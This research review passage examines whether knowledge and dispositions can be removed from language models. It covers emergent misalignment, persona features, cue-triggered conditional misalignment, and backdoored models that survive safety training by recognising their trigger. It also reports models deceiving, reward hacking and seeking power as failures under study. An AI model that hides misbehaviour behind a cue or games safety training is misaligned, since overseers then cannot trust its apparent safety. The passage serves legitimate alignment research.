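REX shows that a large language model can store most of its knowledge of a subject in removable parts and still work well without them. Transformers therefore do not need to store different knowledge in shared weights to function, at least at the level of whole subjects. Ordinary training does not discourage this sharing, since it rewards correct predictions regardless of which weights produce them.

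Training produces some separation by itself. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the router used heavily for hazardous text. The copies made up 3% to 6% of the total, but they received 17% to 27% of the router's weight on hazardous biology texts before the extra training and 65% to 76% afterwards. The high starting share is partly a result of how the experts were chosen, but that choice couldn't have produced it if the experts had no specialisation at all.

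This result supports separate storage of subjects that a developer has chosen in advance, such as biology, but not of single propositions like Henry's belief about his keys. Within the removable experts, thousands of facts may overlap as thoroughly as they did in Network A. EngramEdit comes closer to storing single propositions separately, since its corrections can be switched off a few at a time.

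Changing a model's weights cannot remove knowledge that arrives in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues found that models often reason better from a fact in the prompt than from an edit to the weights. Removal makes a model a worse source of hazardous knowledge, but a model that has truly lost a piece of chemistry could still explain and apply it if a user pasted in the relevant paper or the model found it with a search tool. To limit this, a developer would have to restrict what reaches the model or weaken its general reading skills, and weakening those skills would make it worse at other tasks too.

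### What should count as unlearning?

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for most of these methods. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argue that they should stop. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training texts. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ the texts to forget, the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained on $D$ without $F$:

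$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\; \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that a random training process can produce, $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, and $\tau$ is the tolerated difference. By this standard, gradient ascent counts as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to refuse as alignment. WMDP measures capability suppression because it specifies a subject rather than a set of texts.

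A model may keep abilities it learned from texts even after it unlearns the texts themselves. Suppose a company trains a model on a collection of another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then has to unlearn it. The model might refuse every question in that collection and still be much better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on it. It would pass a test that only checks those questions.

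Yoon and colleagues agree that for many products it may be enough that the model doesn't answer, but they want developers to describe this as controlling output. Retraining a large model for comparison is often too expensive, but they argue that a difficult goal is still a distinct goal, and that researchers can use the best available substitute and say what it is. They also accept keeping the broad term and adding qualifiers as a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier has its own standard of evidence.

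The proposal suits requests to delete someone's data but fits hazardous knowledge less well. As they point out, a retrained model may still know something that also appears in the remaining texts. That can be acceptable for copyright or privacy, but it is a failure when the knowledge is a dangerous procedure, even though the removed texts no longer have any influence. Their categories also have no obvious place for removal in Deeb and Roger's sense, which concerns an answer rather than a set of texts. A method that eliminated the answer from the weights would do more than suppress it, whether or not the result matched a retrained model.

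It would therefore help if developers stated which claim they are making and limited it to what their evidence supports.

| Evidence | What a developer may claim |
|---|---|
| Low scores on a fixed set of questions | The model doesn't answer these questions when asked in this way |
| Scores stay low after rewording and compression | The model's silence survives these particular changes |
| Scores on held-out facts stay low after retraining on others, and match a model that never learned them | This retraining finds no trace of the knowledge |
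| The model has also lost the facts that support the target | Nobody can infer the target by the routes tested |
| The model closely matches one retrained without certain texts, including after further training | Those texts have little remaining influence |
| The developer filtered the texts out before training | The model didn't learn the target from those texts |

In an idealised form of unlearning, Lee and colleagues trained a model to give the same outputs as one that had never seen the information, but the two became distinguishable after a little fine-tuning. The match in the fifth row therefore has to survive further training.

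Each claim in the table can be true while the others are false. A model could match its retrained counterpart and still know the procedure from another source, or show no trace of the procedure and still contain everything needed to reconstruct it. To claim that a model is safe to release, a developer would also need evidence about what it can do when documents and tools supply the missing knowledge, which none of these tests provides.

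## Can a single disposition be removed?

Developers sometimes want to remove a disposition from a model, such as a tendency to flatter users or write insecure code, rather than a body of knowledge. As with facts, the question is whether training can change one disposition and leave the rest alone, but the tests that work for facts don't work for dispositions.

### Why the held-out test doesn't apply

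Flattery is harder to check for than a fact such as the Space Needle's location, which has one right answer. A flattering model might praise a weak poem, accept a user's wrong arithmetic, or abandon a correct diagnosis when the user objects, and someone has to judge each response. Flattery can also appear on any topic, so no subject's name could serve as the key for an edit.

The held-out recovery test works only if the retraining gives no information about what was held out. Deeb and Roger therefore exclude capabilities such as coding, which are hard to split into two halves so that training on one doesn't improve the other. Dispositions have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop flattering, then retrains it to praise weak poems, and it starts praising weak business plans too. The original disposition may have survived in the weights, or the model may have learned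 to flatter again from being trained to praise the poems.

The control for the invented birthdays was a model that had never learned them, so the control here is a model that never flattered. If that model also started praising business plans after training on poems, the return of flattery in the first model would not be evidence that its weights had retained it. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this would often happen.

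### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on narrow bad data leads to broad bad behaviour.

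Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second result suggests that the insecure answers alone did not cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that such answers need not imply bad intentions when the user has a good reason to ask for them.

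The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, although it gave the model only a score for each answer and no bad examples to copy.

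In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside their training topic, respectively. These rates depend partly on how researchers score the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers applied different judges or thresholds to the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

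Even so, a scoring problem can't easily explain the contrast with the control datasets. In emergent misalignment, training one disposition changes others, and these side effects reach much further than most of those that single edits cause between facts. This also rules out a simple version of the held-out test, in which a researcher retrains a model on insecure code and treats broader misbehaviour as a sign of residue, because a model that never had the disposition may respond in the same way.

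Perhaps training could have taught the narrow behaviour without the broad one, but the broad solution was easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere. The search covered only different schedules for one narrow task, so, as with edits to overlapping facts, a clean change may be possible even if ordinary training doesn't find it.

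### A few directions inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the bad advice had changed. This is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from text similar to GPT-4o's pretraining data.

They first measured which features became more active after training on wrong answers, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each one. If $h$ is the list of activations at a token and $d$ is a feature's direction, steering replaces $h$ with

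$$h' = h + \lambda d$$

at every token in one layer. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards whatever the feature represents, and a negative one pushes it away. Wang and colleagues looked for features that could make the original GPT-4o misaligned and make the misaligned models behave better, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They ended up with ten.

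They named the strongest one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o write like a comic villain. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, because this is an effective way to make those answers more probable. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's behaviour changes broadly.

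Other studies found similar results in different models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with single features. This raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62%, and brought the rate in misaligned models back to near its original level. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

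A successful intervention can be weak evidence of where a model stores something, as the earlier experiment with randomly chosen attention heads showed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing its interventions with random ones of the same size. It also extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, which supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present.

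### One handle or several?

If many dispositions depend on a shared direction, it is hard to change one of them alone. But the same direction may let a developer change them all at once, and Wang and colleagues found that this took little training. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

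The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject does more to reverse the change, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread.

A variant of the earlier memory with a topic weight shows how both could happen. Each misbehaviour's score is the sum of its own weight and a weight shared by all misbehaviours. Every weight starts at 0. Suppose training raises the score for insecure code to 4 by the smallest possible update. That update adds 2 to the code weight and 2 to the shared weight, so every other misbehaviour gets a score of 2. The last two rows of the table are alternatives that both start from the second row.

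| | Insecure code | Bad health advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on insecure code | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining on good health advice | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Retraining on secure code undoes both changes exactly. Retraining on health advice lowers the health weight and the shared weight by 1 each but leaves the code weight unchanged, so most of the tendency to write insecure code remains. In this example, changing the shared weight therefore affects every disposition in the cluster, but each disposition also depends on a weight of its own.

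The real cluster involves more than one feature. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its factual answers less accurate, whereas steering it with a sarcasm feature did reduce their accuracy. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. Turning down only the toxic persona might therefore leave some kinds of misbehaviour largely unchanged.

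Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off gets the old behaviour back. In the terms used for facts, steering hides a disposition rather than removing it.

Evidence conflicts on how easily retraining reverses misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many pairings of bad data with later good data on three models and found low rates of misalignment after most of them, even when the two datasets were largely unrelated. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, researchers could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), most retraining methods did little to make unsafe models safer, and one of them lowered Llama 3.1's average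 usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. Wang and colleagues claim only that light retraining can fix this particular kind of misalignment.

### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

A model can look repaired on the usual test questions and still misbehave in situations that resemble its bad training data, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in training, it was still 22.3%.

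Cues other than code also worked. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also repeated the repair that had worked quickly for Wang and colleagues, using up to 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code. The model then passed the standard test. With the Python format as a cue, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, which is about ten times the rate without the cue but still very low. Extensive retraining had therefore greatly weakened the disposition, even when the cue was present. The mixed training data provide much stronger evidence of hidden misbehaviour than this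 repair does.

Developers can also try to prevent the problem during training. In inoculation prompting, they add to the training examples an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, hoping the model will attribute the behaviour to the instruction. They then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with data that had taught GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler when questions had a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models did so rarely or never when the instruction was absent, but nearly always when it was present. For some of them, an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back.

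*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model into an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produced. An instruction and its opposite share most of their words, so they may produce similar states. Whether facts disturb one another also depends on how similarly the model represents them, which doesn't always match how similar they are in meaning.

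Hubinger and colleagues had earlier, in 2024, deliberately trained models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this hidden behaviour could survive several standard kinds of safety training, including training on human feedback and training designed to expose and correct bad behaviour. In some cases, training designed to expose the behaviour instead taught the models to recognise their cue more accurately, so they appeared safer than they were.

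That result showed that a disposition *can* persist, in models designed to test this. Later work found something similar without a deliberately planted cue. Dubiński and colleagues point to a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which context-dependent misalignment remained after training on human feedback. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments with insecure code had an unplanned trigger, the Python format, which appeared in the bad examples but not the good ones.

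These results complicate the idea that dispositions share one direction. Training can change how a model behaves in ordinary conversation while largely sparing its behaviour in some other context, so dispositions do separate to a degree, but by context rather than by the names people give them. The developer wanted to remove malice and keep everything else, but the model lost malice only in the situations that the good examples covered. Edited facts can divide in a similar way, when a model gives the new answer to one form of a question but not to another.

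### Is a repaired model easier to corrupt again?

Testing more contexts can reveal a hidden disposition, but nobody can test every context. Another approach is to measure how quickly the bad behaviour returns when the model is trained on bad data again. Deeb and Roger point out that this measurement needs a baseline, because a fast return means little unless we know how fast a model without the hidden information would learn.

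Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on misaligned answers for different lengths of time, then retrained them on good answers. From each retraining run, they picked the version whose rate of misalignment was closest to the original model's, so that the models behaved about equally well. They then trained these versions on the misaligned data again. Models that had initially been trained on it for longer became misaligned again faster. The same pattern appeared when the first and last rounds taught safe answers and the middle round unsafe ones, and with a harmless disposition to write positive or negative film reviews.

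Their theory explains how models that behave alike can differ in this way. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. At a given point in an answer, let $\pi^{+}$ be the probability that it will turn out aligned and $\pi^{-}$ the probability that it won't. Let $\tilde\pi^{+}$ and $\tilde\pi^{-}$ be the model's probabilities for the next token in each of those two cases. If training changes the model's scores for the possible next tokens by a small amount $\Delta z$, this point in the answer contributes to the change in $S$ in proportion to

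$$\pi^{+}\pi^{-}\,(\tilde\pi^{+}-\tilde\pi^{-})^{T}\,\Delta z$$

A behavioural test estimates how often a model misbehaves, which corresponds to $\pi^{-}$, but gives little information about $\tilde\pi^{-}$, the form that misbehaviour would take if it occurred. Two models might each misbehave once in a thousand answers, but one might do so in exactly the style of the old bad data. Training on more of that data would then push that model back towards misalignment faster than the other.

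Huang and colleagues didn't measure these quantities directly in their language models, and they present the experiments only as consistent with the theory. The repaired model might also relearn faster because it has already trained on the bad dataset's questions, format and typical answer length, and not because it kept the disposition. A test that isolates the disposition would compare the repaired model with one first trained for just as long on *good* answers to the same questions in the same format. Still, the result is a sound reason for Huang and colleagues' advice to developers, "do not audit alignment by behavior alone".

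### Ten failures and an automated researcher

The most extensive recent attempt to reduce particular dispositions did judge them by behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten failures:

- caving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with disguised harmful requests
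- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool output
- taking harmful or covert action to gain power
- deception under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

The agents worked on one failure at a time, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

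$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method got zero if it failed to improve on even one benchmark. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The chosen methods mostly still worked in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

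These reductions are real but partial. With all its parts in place, the system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs on sycophancy. The unseen benchmarks also didn't test every form of a failure. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and note that a fix for one may not help with the other, so each unseen benchmark tested the same mechanism in new material. If "deception" covers several mechanisms, a developer who asks whether a model has lost its disposition to deceive may be asking about several dispositions.

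To check for side effects, they tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule would miss most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. Mathematics fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Each drop was within the margin of error, but instruction-following is unlikely to have fallen in all ten cases by chance.

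The check also covered only abilities, not other dispositions, so a method could have reduced flattery while increasing some other failure without being caught. Emergent misalignment makes this the most worrying kind of side effect. Chen and colleagues recognise that fixing one failure can worsen another. In a further experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten failures together, rejecting any method that made one of them significantly worse. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score in the audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Improving ten failures together with so few examples is consistent with a shared handle, although the early version had already had some alignment training.

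Chen and colleagues found that behaviour improved in the situations they tested. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their results don't show whether the old dispositions would come back.

### When is a disposition gone?

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal can be adapted to a disposition that came from known training data. Let $D$ record whether a model trained on insecure code or on secure code, and let $U(\theta)$ be its weights after the repair. The disposition is certainly gone if

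$$I\big(U(\theta);\,D\big) = 0$$

so that nobody could tell from the repaired weights which kind of code the model had seen. This asks for more than is necessary, since a model could remember some harmless detail of the insecure examples without any tendency to imitate them. But it identifies the right comparison, which is with a model that had the same history except for the bad answers.

The repaired model and this control should behave alike on ordinary questions and on questions that imitate the format, subject and instructions of the bad data. The features linked to misalignment should also be equally active in both. Measuring these features can reveal a change before it shows in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on data that was only 5% incorrect, the toxic persona feature became more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

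The two models should also be equally hard to corrupt. Suppose researchers train both on the same bad data and count the examples that each needs to reach a chosen rate of misbehaviour. The repaired model's head start is then

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{repaired}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

If the control needs 1,000 examples to learn the disposition and the repaired model needs 200 to relearn it, the head start is 0.8, and part of the disposition remains. A head start near zero is evidence that the disposition is gone, unless the repair has made the model slow to learn anything. Some methods aim to slow learning in this way, so researchers should check that both models learn an unrelated, harmless disposition at the same speed. They should also check whether the bad behaviour returns after long training on other tasks.

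Even a model that passed all these tests could become misaligned again, because the control model, which never had the disposition, can also become misaligned. Both learned about villains from ordinary text, and training on a few thousand bad examples can make either act like one. Preventing this might require removing the knowledge that lets a model write or understand a villain in a story. A disposition can therefore be removed only in the sense that the model is no closer to acquiring it than the control is.

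A tendency such as flattery may have no suitable control. If a model picked it up gradually throughout training, nobody has a copy with the same history that doesn't flatter. A developer could report how often the model still flatters, in how many kinds of situations, and after how much further training, but would have no basis for saying that the disposition is gone.
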